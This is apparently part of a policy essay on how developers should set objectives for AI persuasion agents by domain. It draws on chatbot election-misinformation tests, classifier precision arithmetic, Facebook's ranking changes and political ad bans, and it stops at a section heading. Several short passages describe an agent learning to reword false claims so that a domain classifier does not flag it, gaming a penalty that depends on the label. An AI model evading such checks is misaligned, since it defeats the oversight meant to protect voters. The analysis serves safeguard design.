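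Language models already seem fairly good at choosing the right action in professional settings. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave 12 models 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. On average the models scored 95.9% for recommending what professional standards require, but they cited the right professional rule much less often, in 25.6% to 76.9% of answers depending on the model. An agent that does the right thing for a general reason may go wrong when a specific exception applies. Three of the 12 models also graded the answers, without knowing which model had written each one. None of the scenarios rewarded a model for changing anyone's mind, so a model trained to persuade could do worse.

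### Getting the voting rules right

An agent can be neutral and honest and still tell people the wrong deadline. This risk is growing because Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude now answer questions about the midterm elections, as *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions from Google's search suggestions (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

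Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem. The services refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A developer who measured only errors would count these unanswered questions as safe, even though they leave Spanish speakers with less help than English speakers. Incomplete answers are also a problem. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear.

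A chatbot's answers about elections can be free of factual errors and still leave out useful information. *AI and Elections* (States United Democracy Center, 2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in 2025, and none from either in a later test in three states, according to CyberScoop. Across the study, the chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, according to States United Democracy Center.

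A civic objective should therefore reward correct answers and make a referral to the election office better than a guess. Suppose that the agent earns 1 for a correct and complete answer, 0 for a referral and −9 for an error that could cost someone a vote. If p is its chance of being right, answering is worth more than a referral when

p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 0.9. An agent that is right two times in three would average −2.3 and should refer every voter. That is harsher than the test results justify for Claude, because fewer than half of the errors found across all the services could have misled a voter. The agent also has to judge p separately for each question, and it may be badly wrong about its own reliability.

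Better sources can raise p. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show American voters registration and polling-place information from Democracy Works and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Even so, a developer should test every public version of an agent, because the same question may get an answer in English and a refusal in Spanish.

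## Detect the domain and check the result

A developer who gives one agent separate objectives for politics, health and shopping needs a way to tell which domain a conversation belongs to. The usual tool is a classifier, a model that labels text. When it mislabels a conversation, the agent pursues the wrong objective.

### How often a flag is right

Some classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. *Global Crises and National Policies* (2026) describes one for German-language media, trained on tweets and news articles in 56 political categories. It splits long articles into pieces and gives each piece a probability for every category. Other researchers describe the task in words to a general language model. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), Meta's open model Llama 3.3 sorted about 187 million posts into political and non-political. Classifiers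 can also use clues outside a post's text. According to Stepanov and Gupta in *Political Content in Feeds*, Facebook looks at the comments on a post to help decide whether it is political.

Recall is the share of political texts that the classifier flags. A false positive is a text that it flags although the text isn't political, and the false positive rate is the share of non-political texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are right. If b is the share of all texts that are political, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

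precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Precision therefore depends on how common politics is. Stepanov and Gupta put political content at about 3% of what Americans see on Facebook. Suppose that 3% of the agent's conversations are political too, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 conversations, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
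| Political | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Not political | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

Only 270 of the 755 flags are right, or about 36%, although the classifier labels almost 95% of all conversations correctly.

Testing a classifier on equal numbers of political and non-political texts hides how often its flags would be wrong where political texts are rare. The Llama classifier correctly labelled 97% of 500 posts, half of them political. If it makes mistakes equally often on both kinds, about 6% of its flags would be wrong in the study's own data, where it labelled a third of the posts political, but half would be wrong where only 3% of posts are political.

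Small tests also leave precision very uncertain. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of 250 non-political texts, the true rate could be from about 2.3% to 7.7% because of sampling error alone. In the example, precision would then be between 27% and 55%. Developers should therefore label mostly ordinary, non-political conversations.

### What the errors do to a ban and a penalty

Under a ban on political persuasion, the agent in the example would refuse 270 political requests and 485 requests about other things. Another 30 political conversations would continue under R. The ban does more harm than good if a needless refusal does more than 56% (270/485) as much harm as a political conversation that continues under R.

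The developer can raise the probability at which the classifier flags a text. If this lowered the false positive rate to 0.5% and recall to 60%, 79% of flags would be right, but the classifier would miss 120 of the 300 political conversations.

The developer needs to be surer of the domain label before changing an agent's objective than before adding a penalty for false claims. If an agent selling shampoo is wrongly labeled political, it makes no sense to reward it for how well a buyer can state two candidates' positions. A penalty for false claims does much less damage, because the agent shouldn't make false claims either way. But a penalty that depends on the label also gives the agent a reason to avoid being labeled. If the word "tax" triggers the label, the agent can learn to make the same false claim in other words.

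Facebook has wrongly flagged advertisements as political, and missed political ones, on a large scale. It requires advertisers to declare political advertisements and looks for undeclared ones. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, examined 33.8 million advertisements from 2020 and early 2021. They estimated that 55% of the undeclared advertisements that Facebook flagged as political were not political. One was a Las Vegas car dealer's advertisement for new models, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook*. Facebook also missed almost 117,000 advertisements from clearly political advertisers, giving it a recall of 22%.

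By these figures, Facebook wrongly flagged only about 0.14% of non-political advertisements, but most of its flags were wrong because undeclared political advertisements were rare. The audit leaves out advertisements that Facebook stopped before they ran, so Facebook's overall recall was probably higher than 22%.

The consequences of such errors became more serious in October 2025, when Meta stopped accepting political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the European Union. It blamed new EU rules that it called unworkable (*Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*, 2025). Three months later, 14 candidates from Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party, placed 181 advertisements on Facebook, and Meta classified 19 of them as political. *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026), by the Hungarian fact-checking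 site Lakmusz, reports these figures from the research institute Political Capital. They imply a recall of about 10%. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) cites a similar estimate, that Meta misses 92.3% of undeclared political advertisements in the EU.

Meanwhile, Meta blocked newspapers' subscription offers and a promotion for a gardening story, according to CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025). So the ban stopped some advertisers who were not campaigning and let most of those candidates' advertisements through.

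### Google's category for risky topics

A label for politics misses health conversations and the riskier kinds of shopping. Google uses a broader category, "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), in its manual for the people who rate its search results. The September 2025 edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), which was still current in October 2026, applies the label to topics on which content could seriously affect people's health, safety or finances, or society as a whole.

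| Google's category | Harm that raters consider | Example for a persuasion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Health or Safety | Damage to mental, physical or emotional health, or to safety, including online | Vaccines and supplements |
| Financial Security | Damage to people's ability to support themselves and their families | Investment funds |
| Government, Civics & Society | Damage to groups of people, public institutions or issues of public interest, including elections | Candidates and voting rules |
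| Other | Other damage to people or society | Topics that fit none of the above |

Raters place topics on a spectrum. Buying prescription drugs clearly belongs in the category, a review of a type of car may belong, and buying pencils almost certainly doesn't. In doubtful cases, raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask their friends, as they would about shampoo.

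This taxonomy suits the persuasion agent because it sorts topics by possible harm. A supplement for a frightened patient counts as a health topic even though it is for sale, which matches its scores on Satz's parameters. The 2013 version was much too broad. According to Rijo's *Explaining YMYL* (2026), it covered any page used for a monetary transaction, and so included most online shops.

Google uses the category to demand more accuracy and trustworthiness, and a persuasion agent could sensibly use it the same way. But the category is too coarse to select an objective. Polling station opening times and a speech for a candidate both fall under civics, and only the speech needs an objective that protects the voter's judgement. A developer would have to separate information from persuasion within civics, and finer labels are harder to assign accurately. The German classifier with 56 categories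 had an average recall of 60% and an average precision of 58%.

### Conversations that fit two domains

One way to handle mixed conversations is to let a text have several labels. *Climate Change in the European Political Debate* (2026) did this for social media posts in six languages. A language model checked for each of five topics separately, so a post could belong to several of them or to none. But a developer who knows that a conversation concerns both health and politics still has to choose an objective. Asking which decision the agent is trying to influence can help.

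A parent asks the health department's agent whether her daughter needs the vaccine to start school. The agent can follow the health objective when it states the rule and helps her book an appointment. If the parent asks whether schools should be allowed to require vaccination and the agent argues for the mandate, the civic objective should apply to that reply because the agent is trying to influence a public decision.

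A shopper who is boycotting one company wants shampoo from any other. Her reason may be political, but the adviser can treat the boycott like any other need under the shopping objective, provided that it records the boycott at the start. If the boycotted company's agent tries to persuade her that the boycott is unjust, the agent has begun a political argument, even though the company only wants a sale.

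**A firm's advertisement on climate policy.** An oil company might advertise its petrol, its own cuts in emissions or its opposition to a carbon tax. The petrol advertisement is about shopping and the tax advertisement is civic, but the one about emissions could be meant to attract customers or to head off regulation, and the text alone may not show which. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) explains that Meta labels advertisements using advertisers' own declarations, human review and automated checks of the text, images, targeting and linked page. Meta sometimes changes the label later.

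Simpler tests for political content work badly. CJR reports that Meta's filter reacts to words, so a headline such as "How can we tackle climate change?" can trigger a rejection. Political Capital instead treats everything advertised on a candidate's page as political, which would include one Hungarian candidate's advertisement about a salt cave. Legal definitions of political advertising differ from both tests.

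A shopper might ask why a phone costs more than it did last year. If a tariff is the reason, the agent can say so and keep helping her choose. If she then asks whether tariffs are a good idea, the next reply needs the civic objective, so the classifier has to label each turn separately. The classifier should also check the agent's replies, because the agent could raise the subject itself. "Buy now, before the next tariff" is still a sales pitch, and the ordinary limit on false claims should cover it.

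### The strictest rule, a blend or a question

When a conversation fits two domains, the developer can apply the strictest limits from both, because an agent can avoid false claims and publish its political messages at the same time. The developer can't choose an objective this way, since helping parents understand a vaccine is neither stricter nor looser than helping voters understand two candidates. Adding a second classifier also increases false positives. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary conversations, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 9.75%.

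Another option is to blend the objectives according to the classifier's confidence. Let q be the probability that a conversation is political, and U the share of people who can state both candidates' positions. The agent then maximises

(1 − q)R + qU

In the campaign example, the most deceptive message scored 56% on R and 22% on U, and the balanced one scored 45% and 60%. Their blended scores are 0.56 − 0.34q and 0.45 + 0.15q, where q is the classifier's confidence. The deceptive message scores higher only when q is below about 0.22. Near that threshold, a slight change in q switches the agent from one message to the other instead of producing a compromise between them. The agent also gains if it can word a political message so that q falls.

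The agent can also ask, "Would you like help choosing a phone, or do you want to discuss the tariff?" This works well when the agent is unsure what the user wants, because only the user knows. Asking the client is less reliable, since the client may have a reason to lie.

Facebook's experience suggests that clients' answers depend on the consequences. When advertisers only had to confirm their identity and name the funder, they themselves declared more than 98% of the advertisements that Le Pochat and colleagues found labelled as political, though that figure excludes political advertisements that nobody labelled. The European ban put honest advertisers at a disadvantage, because Meta automatically blocked publishers that had obtained its certification for political advertising. The French newspaper La Croix got its advertisements back after removing the certification.

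When several domains fit, the agent should probably apply the limits of all of them but choose one objective, based on the decision it is trying to influence, rather than blend several. If that decision is unclear, it should ask the user.

### Checks before and after the change

A developer can test whether an agent behaves differently in politics by writing matched pairs of prompts that differ only in domain. One prompt might ask for a message about a shampoo whose maker has cut its price by 4%, and the other for a message about a mayor who has cut bus fares by 4%. Both should contain the same number of facts and leave the same gaps, which an agent might fill with invented details. The developer can then compare the false claims and one-sided descriptions in the two sets of messages.

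Near misses are useful for testing the classifier. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people tried to place 238 advertisements on Facebook before the 2018 American elections. These included advertisements for Veterans Day events and national parks, which a reviewer might mistake for election advertising. Le Pochat and colleagues report that Facebook wrongly prohibited ten of the 238. The audit did not test whether Facebook missed real election advertisements, so a developer would need to add political examples written in ordinary commercial language.

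Experiments with people also need controls that match across domains. Akbulut and colleagues compared their AI with information cards, but the health cards were presented as reviews from focus groups and the finance cards as the views of analysts. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI seemed weaker on health.

A developer who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Developers should therefore choose the main measure for each domain, and the size of change that would count as a failure, before training.

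The agent's conduct and its effect on people need separate measures. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appealing to fear or guilt was associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. An agent could therefore stop appealing to fear or guilt without becoming less influential. The researchers also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, so simulations alone could give a misleading estimate of how often an agent uses such tactics.

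**Harm in unlabelled content.** Suppose 21 of the 300 political conversations in the example (7%) contain a false claim. The developer adds a penalty only for flagged conversations, and the agent learns to avoid the flag in half of the 300. The share with a false claim falls to 2% (3 conversations) in the 150 still flagged and rises to 14% (21 conversations) in the other 150. A check of only the flagged conversations would show a large improvement, even though the total has risen from 21 to 24.

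The developer therefore has to measure harm across all conversations. A random sample is inefficient, because 1,000 unflagged conversations in the original example would include only about three political ones. It is better to sample heavily from known political clients and from conversations that the classifier almost flagged.

Harm can also move outside the system. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) predicts that the European ban will push campaign money into undisclosed payments to influencers. This prediction rests on argument rather than measurement, but a developer who bans political work could check for a similar shift by tracking what former clients do.

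The developer should report recall and false positives for each language, because an average can hide large differences. Le Pochat and colleagues found that Facebook missed 0.85% of the advertisements on clearly political pages in the United States, but up to 45% in some other countries. Translating an English test is not enough, because parties, slang and disputed issues differ from place to place. Local writers should compose new examples.

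### How many messages a test needs

El and Zou found that training raised one model's rate of election disinformation from 5.70% to 6.97% of messages, but they tested only 1,024 messages per version. To plan a better test, let p₁ and p₂ be the rates before and after training. The number of messages needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

As before, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 5.7% to 7.0%,

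n = 7.85 × (0.0538 + 0.0651) / 0.013² ≈ 5,500

With the unrounded 6.97%, the answer is about 5,800. By the same formula, a test with 1,024 messages per group would detect this rise only about 22% of the time.

The formula assumes independent messages and a perfect grader. If the agent writes six messages about each candidate, they will resemble one another, and a correlation of 0.1 between them raises the number needed by half, to between 8,000 and 9,000. Grading errors can raise it even more. A grader that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of accurate messages makes the two groups look more alike, which raises the number needed to roughly 12,000 per group.

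Comparing domains takes even more messages. Suppose that false claims rise from 5.7% to 6.97% in politics but stay at 5.7% in shopping. Even with a perfect grader, a developer needs about 11,000 messages from each domain before training and another 11,000 from each afterward, or 44,000 in total, to show that the change in politics is larger. An agent can write that many messages cheaply, but measuring their effects on real voters and shoppers would cost far more.

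## Learn from Facebook's separate treatment of civic and health posts

Facebook has gone further than any other company on record in giving civic and health content its own objective. It did this in its News Feed, the personalised list of posts people see when they open the app. Unlike the persuasion agent, which writes messages, the feed selects which ones people see. This gives publishers and politicians a reason to write the kind it selects.

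### One score for every post

In January 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) it expected them to produce. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, gives two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. The company was also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

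Under the new system, a like was worth one point, a reaction (such as an angry face) or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook multiplied these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Like R, the score had no term for a post's subject. It also had no term for tone, so a furious comment earned as many points as a grateful one.

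Suppose that 1,000 people see a clinic's notice about free flu vaccinations and another 1,000 see an angry post about a political party. These invented figures leave out the multipliers.

| Response | Points each | Clinic notice | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 150 (150 points) | 15 (15 points) |
| Reactions | 5 | 6 (30 points) | 25 (125 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 2 (10 points) | 10 (50 points) |
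| Significant comments | 30 | 2 (60 points) | 12 (360 points) |
| Total | | 160 responses, 250 points | 62 responses, 550 points |

The notice gets more than twice as many responses, but the angry post gets more than twice as many points, mostly from 12 comments.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, which the team blamed on the new algorithm. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

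These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. Some independent evidence suggests that the change affected what people published. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* covers posts by pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. The political share of these posts was 15.5% higher in the first year after the change, and 22.1% higher over four years, than a statistical model predicted it would have been without the change. These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would rise to about 21% in the first year and 22% over the four years. The share rose because pages posted less about other subjects, while the number of political posts hardly changed. The four-year figure is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because those years included a pandemic and a presidential election.

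The 2018 score succeeded by its own measure. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

### An exception for civic and health posts

Facebook gave health posts special treatment before civic posts. In *Addressing Sensational Health Claims*, Yeh announced that from June 2019 Facebook would show some health posts lower in the feed, including those that promised miracle cures or used health claims to sell products such as weight-loss pills. Facebook identified these posts by phrases they often contain. The change penalized particular faults and left the 2018 score in place for other health posts.

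In spring 2020, Facebook changed the score itself for civic and health posts. Its data scientists had become concerned about a component called downstream MSI, which moved a post up the feed if Facebook predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In simplified form,

score = D + wS

where D is the points a post earns directly, S is the points Facebook expects from later reshares, and w is the weight on those later points. Early tests showed that reducing w for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, though Hagey and Horwitz do not give the size of the effect.

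Let S be 400 for the angry post and 20 for the clinic notice. With w = 1, the angry post scores 950 points and the clinic notice 270. With w = 0 for both, they score 550 and 250. The change cuts the angry post's lead from 680 points to 300 but doesn't put the clinic notice first, because the direct comments still count in full.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of content. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He was judging a correction to the MSI score by its effect on that same score. A developer who accepts that test can never give up much engagement for accuracy, even when the trade would be worthwhile.

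Another reason Facebook's staff wanted a general rule was that the civic classifier did not have high coverage in many countries at risk of unrest, according to an internal memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. In the memo, the team concerned with violence in society proposed removing downstream MSI from all content in those countries. It also wanted to test slowing down posts that spread unusually fast and demoting posts that had already passed through several reshares. The team considered such rules "more defensible" because Facebook would be changing how posts spread, not judging individual posts. In its experience, such rules had also caught the largest share of potentially dangerous content in crises in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

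Low coverage can make a special rule harmful as well as less beneficial. Suppose Facebook recognises the clinic notice as a health post but doesn't recognise the angry post as civic. The notice drops to 250 points while the angry post keeps all 950, so the angry post's lead grows from 680 points to 700. The clinic would have been slightly better off without the special rule.

A general rule avoids this, but it also reduces the spread of recipes and holiday photographs. If politics is a small part of the feed, most of the lost engagement would come from posts like these. This explains why Zuckerberg could accept the change for civic and health posts and resist it for the rest.

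Around the 2020 election, Facebook took cruder emergency measures, such as limiting the distribution of live videos that its systems predicted might relate to the election. In an internal memo the following year, Facebook acknowledged that this had affected a lot of normal content, including some that had nothing to do with the election. Facebook also stopped recommending civic and political groups, and it made that measure permanent.

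### From changing signals to demoting politics

In February 2021, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook started testing ways to show people less political content. Stepanov and Gupta, who kept a public log of the changes, wrote that users did not want politics to take over their feeds. The tests began with a small share of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then the United States. Facebook exempted content from government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities, so it began to treat civic and health content somewhat differently.

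By August, Facebook said it was putting less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* quotes a 2023 Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, according to which Facebook had gone further and removed all the weight it gave to predicted comments and shares. According to a longer excerpt on Election Law Blog, the overhaul also covered health posts, and Facebook began to favour posts that users considered worth their time.

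In the example, removing comments and reshares leaves the angry post with 140 points and the clinic notice with 180, so the notice now ranks first. Many people like the notice, and it no longer ranks lower because few of them want to argue about it.

Zuckerberg and Meta's board wanted to go further. In late 2021, they considered several options and chose the most drastic, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Demoting a topic pushes down careful election reports along with insults, whereas removing the comment signal affects angry posts more than calm ones.

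The change had poor results. Views of established news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, probably because established publishers cover more of the topics Facebook had classified as sensitive. Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports a fall of 40% to 60% for outlets such as CNN and Fox News. Complaints about misinformation rose, and people gave less to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool in the first half of 2022. About 60% of American users thought Facebook was bad for politics both before and after the change.

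Zuckerberg ended the stronger demotion by the end of June 2022. Facebook had tested it only in the United States and Canada. In July, Facebook applied the milder change, which put less emphasis on comments and shares, to political posts worldwide.

According to internal documents quoted by Social Media Today, political content fell from 6% of what people viewed in their feeds around the 2020 election to less than 3% by the time of the Journal's report. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because people post less about politics after an election.

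### How far news and politicians fell

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), who work outside the company, tried to measure the effect on publishers in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They counted likes and other reactions, as a stand-in for views, on 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions per news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by 21 large pages unconnected with news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78%.

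The size of the fall depends partly on the starting point. News posts averaged 2,397 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, a period that included a presidential election, and about 520 at their lowest. The fall is still about two-thirds when measured from the average of 1,551 in the period before April 2020.

Talaga and colleagues make a good case that the algorithm was responsible. The news organisations did not post less, visits to a sample of their websites stayed fairly steady, and news sharing did not fall in the same way on other platforms. Before 2021, reactions to news and to the other pages had moved roughly in parallel. The two largest drops in reactions to news, in spring 2022 and summer 2023, happened around the time of announced changes.

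Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other pages to estimate what would have happened to news if Facebook had left it alone. News kept 22% of its reactions while the other pages reached 178% of theirs, so relative to those pages news fell by

1 − 0.22/1.78 ≈ 88%

But demoting news leaves more room in the feed for posts from Netflix and Walmart. If that is why reactions to their posts rose, the comparison counts the same effect twice, and the 78% fall is the better estimate.

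It is also hard to attribute the fall to any particular change, because the data are observational and Facebook made 399 relevant policy announcements between 2016 and 2025, so almost any turning point will be close to one of them. The 40 national outlets may not represent local news. Reactions are an imperfect measure of views, although Talaga and colleagues did check reactions against views.

*Demographic Divides* found that the 2021 change reduced the number of political posts by only 0.4% to 0.6% and left their share unchanged. It counted what pages published, not what Facebook showed people, so its result is compatible with that of Talaga and colleagues if publishers carried on as before and far fewer people saw their posts. Talaga and colleagues also found that news organisations kept posting at a steady rate.

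*A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) provides more direct evidence from Italy, using actual view counts. Posts by members of parliament who were re-elected in 2022 fell from about 53,000 views each to 15,000, a drop of 72%. The decline began in autumn 2021, about ten months before Meta announced that the policy applied worldwide. Giglietto also notes that Meta's reports to the European Union on its conduct during elections did not mention the policy. He compared groups of political accounts with one another, not with shops or sports teams, so he cannot rule out a general loss of interest in politics as firmly as Talaga and colleagues can.

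His most useful result for a developer is that total weekly views went up for the accounts he calls extremist, which mostly attack institutions and vaccines. Their views per post fell only modestly, and they posted much more. A developer who checked only the average reach of a post would have missed the increase. The same could happen with a persuasion agent if a client responded to a limit on each conversation by buying more conversations.

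Fortune (2024) reports that on Instagram, which Meta also owns, five accounts that often post about voting or reproductive rights lost an estimated 65% of their reach per post over ten weeks. Five accounts are too few to support a general figure, but they illustrate a practical difficulty. Reproductive rights involve both health and politics, so a rule meant for partisan argument can reduce the reach of information that people need.

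In January 2025, Meta reversed the policy. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated that September, Meta promises to treat political posts more like other posts and says users can choose how much politics they see. Reactions to news rose from 633 per post to 1,193, but Talaga and colleagues found that only outlets of low and medium quality gained. Views of Italian politicians' posts recovered to about 65% of their earlier level.

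Reactions fell when the policy began and rose when it ended, which is useful evidence that the policy caused both changes. However, Talaga and colleagues put the turning point in early December 2024, a month before the announcement, although their margin of error includes the announcement date. Donald Trump's return to office may also have raised interest in the news.

The outside evidence and the internal documents differ on which publishers lost most. The documents show trusted publishers losing more than others, while Talaga and colleagues found the largest losses among low-quality outlets, which had attracted the most reactions. The documents cover the stronger demotion, which ended in mid-2022, and use users' opinions of which outlets to trust. Talaga and colleagues studied several years and used ratings based partly on fact-checkers. Both findings could be right, but a developer should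 not assume that demoting politics will reliably favour either good or bad sources.

### Banning political advertisements

Facebook also tried bans, but only on advertisements. It accepted no new political advertisements in the week before the November 2020 election, although campaigns could keep running those it had already approved. After the vote, Facebook and Google stopped all political advertising until mid-December. Brennen and Perault (2021), of Duke University, studied both bans using spending records and 22 interviews with candidates and strategists.

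Facebook had argued that the pause on new advertisements would give fact-checkers and journalists time to examine the existing ones, but few did. By the end of the campaign, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had only seven entries in its collection of checked political advertisements. Brennen and Perault found little evidence that either ban reduced misinformation, but they did not check the accuracy of the advertisements themselves, so they could have missed a modest improvement. They also argue that the bans made it harder for campaigns to answer false claims in ordinary posts, which could still spread.

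The ban on new advertisements led some Democratic campaigns to run vaguer messages about an election that was coming soon. Facebook would have rejected an advertisement saying "Today is the last day to vote" if a campaign had submitted it a week early, because it was not yet true.

Poorer campaigns probably suffered most. Earlier research had found that fewer than 10% of candidates for state legislatures advertised on television, while about 40% advertised on Facebook. Rich campaigns could prepare spare advertisements in advance and pay consultants to find other outlets, which they needed to do because Facebook's system malfunctioned. One large Democratic agency had trouble getting as many as 70% of its advertisements approved or reactivated. Most problems lasted less than two days, but they occurred in the last week of the campaign.

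Brennen and Perault think the bans also hurt Democrats more than Republicans. In their sample of congressional races, Democrats spent 43% more on Facebook, and they relied more on small donations, which Facebook advertisements helped raise. This conclusion is less certain because more Democrats than Republicans agreed to be interviewed.

During the two Senate runoffs in Georgia that winter, Democratic groups spent some of the money on local influencers instead. They paid $1,100 to one woman with a YouTube channel about beauty and lifestyle. This is a precedent for AlgoSoc's prediction that the European ban will push campaign money towards influencers.

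When Facebook allowed political advertising in Georgia again on 16 December, users' feeds changed quickly. The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook's Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* describes a panel of 58 users who shared what they saw. Before then, news organisations supplied most of the election content. Afterwards, just over a third of the most common sources were partisan campaign sites. One advertisement reached about a million users in the state with the debunked claim that a candidate was "China-bought". The panel was small, and more than a third of its active members saw no election content.

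*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, tested whether the political advertisements people see affect how they vote. The researchers worked with Meta to remove these advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

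Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, polarisation, donations, trust in the election or political knowledge. The researchers could rule out an effect on knowledge larger than 0.043 standard deviations, which is small compared with the 0.67 gap between people with and without a college degree. The results were much the same for a separate group that lost only the advertisements campaigns had aimed at them using personal data.

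One likely reason is that campaigns mostly weren't trying to change minds. Of the presidential ads people saw on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. Most went to the party's own supporters.

The advertisements could still have been worth a campaign's money, even if their effect was too small for a study of this size to detect. They were so cheap that the data are consistent with up to 30 net votes per $1,000, or as little as about $33 a vote. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of $170 a vote for television.

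Banning political advertisements, or AI persuasion, could still make a difference. The experiment covered the end of a presidential race in which nearly everyone knew both candidates, and Allcott and colleagues expect larger effects earlier in a campaign or in less prominent elections. Those are the elections in which candidates most often depend on Facebook because they cannot afford television. Campaigns also could not adapt to the experiment, since they did not know who was in it. A short advertisement in a feed is a much weaker form of persuasion than the conversations in the petition experiments.

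### Which of these changes to copy

The developer of a persuasion agent could copy any of these measures. Changing a signal means no longer rewarding the agent for responses that bad messages tend to produce, such as angry replies or forwarded messages. Facebook's experience most strongly supports changing a signal, because its tests found less false content and people could still discuss politics. But this change probably won't change many minds. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists another experiment from the same project, which found that reshares spread political news further but had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

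The developer must also be willing to give up the signal. If the developer tests a new civic objective by checking whether R falls, as Zuckerberg tested changes against MSI, it will almost always keep the old objective. It makes more sense to decide in advance how far R may fall under the new objective.

If a developer demoted politics as a subject, the agent would get less reward from every political conversation, good or bad. That would give it a reason to steer users away from politics, the context manipulation incentive that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. Users may not want that. According to an internal Facebook presentation quoted by Techdirt, most users wanted to see at least as much civic content as they already did, but disliked divisiveness and misinformation. A developer should therefore find out what users object to and penalise that instead of the whole subject.

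Brennen and Perault recommend that platforms announce any change to their rules on political advertising at least six months before an election, and publish a report on its effects six to twelve months after the change takes effect. Both recommendations would suit a developer who stops taking political clients. Early notice would make the ban fairer, because large campaigns can replace a supplier in a few weeks, but a candidate for a state legislature with one volunteer may need most of those six months.

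## Compare the rules now in force and who sets them

Most developers build an agent on a model that another company supplies. The supplier's terms limit which objectives the developer can choose, and the law restricts both companies. As of December 2026, AI companies are generally stricter about politics than about shopping, while the law is often stricter about shopping.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

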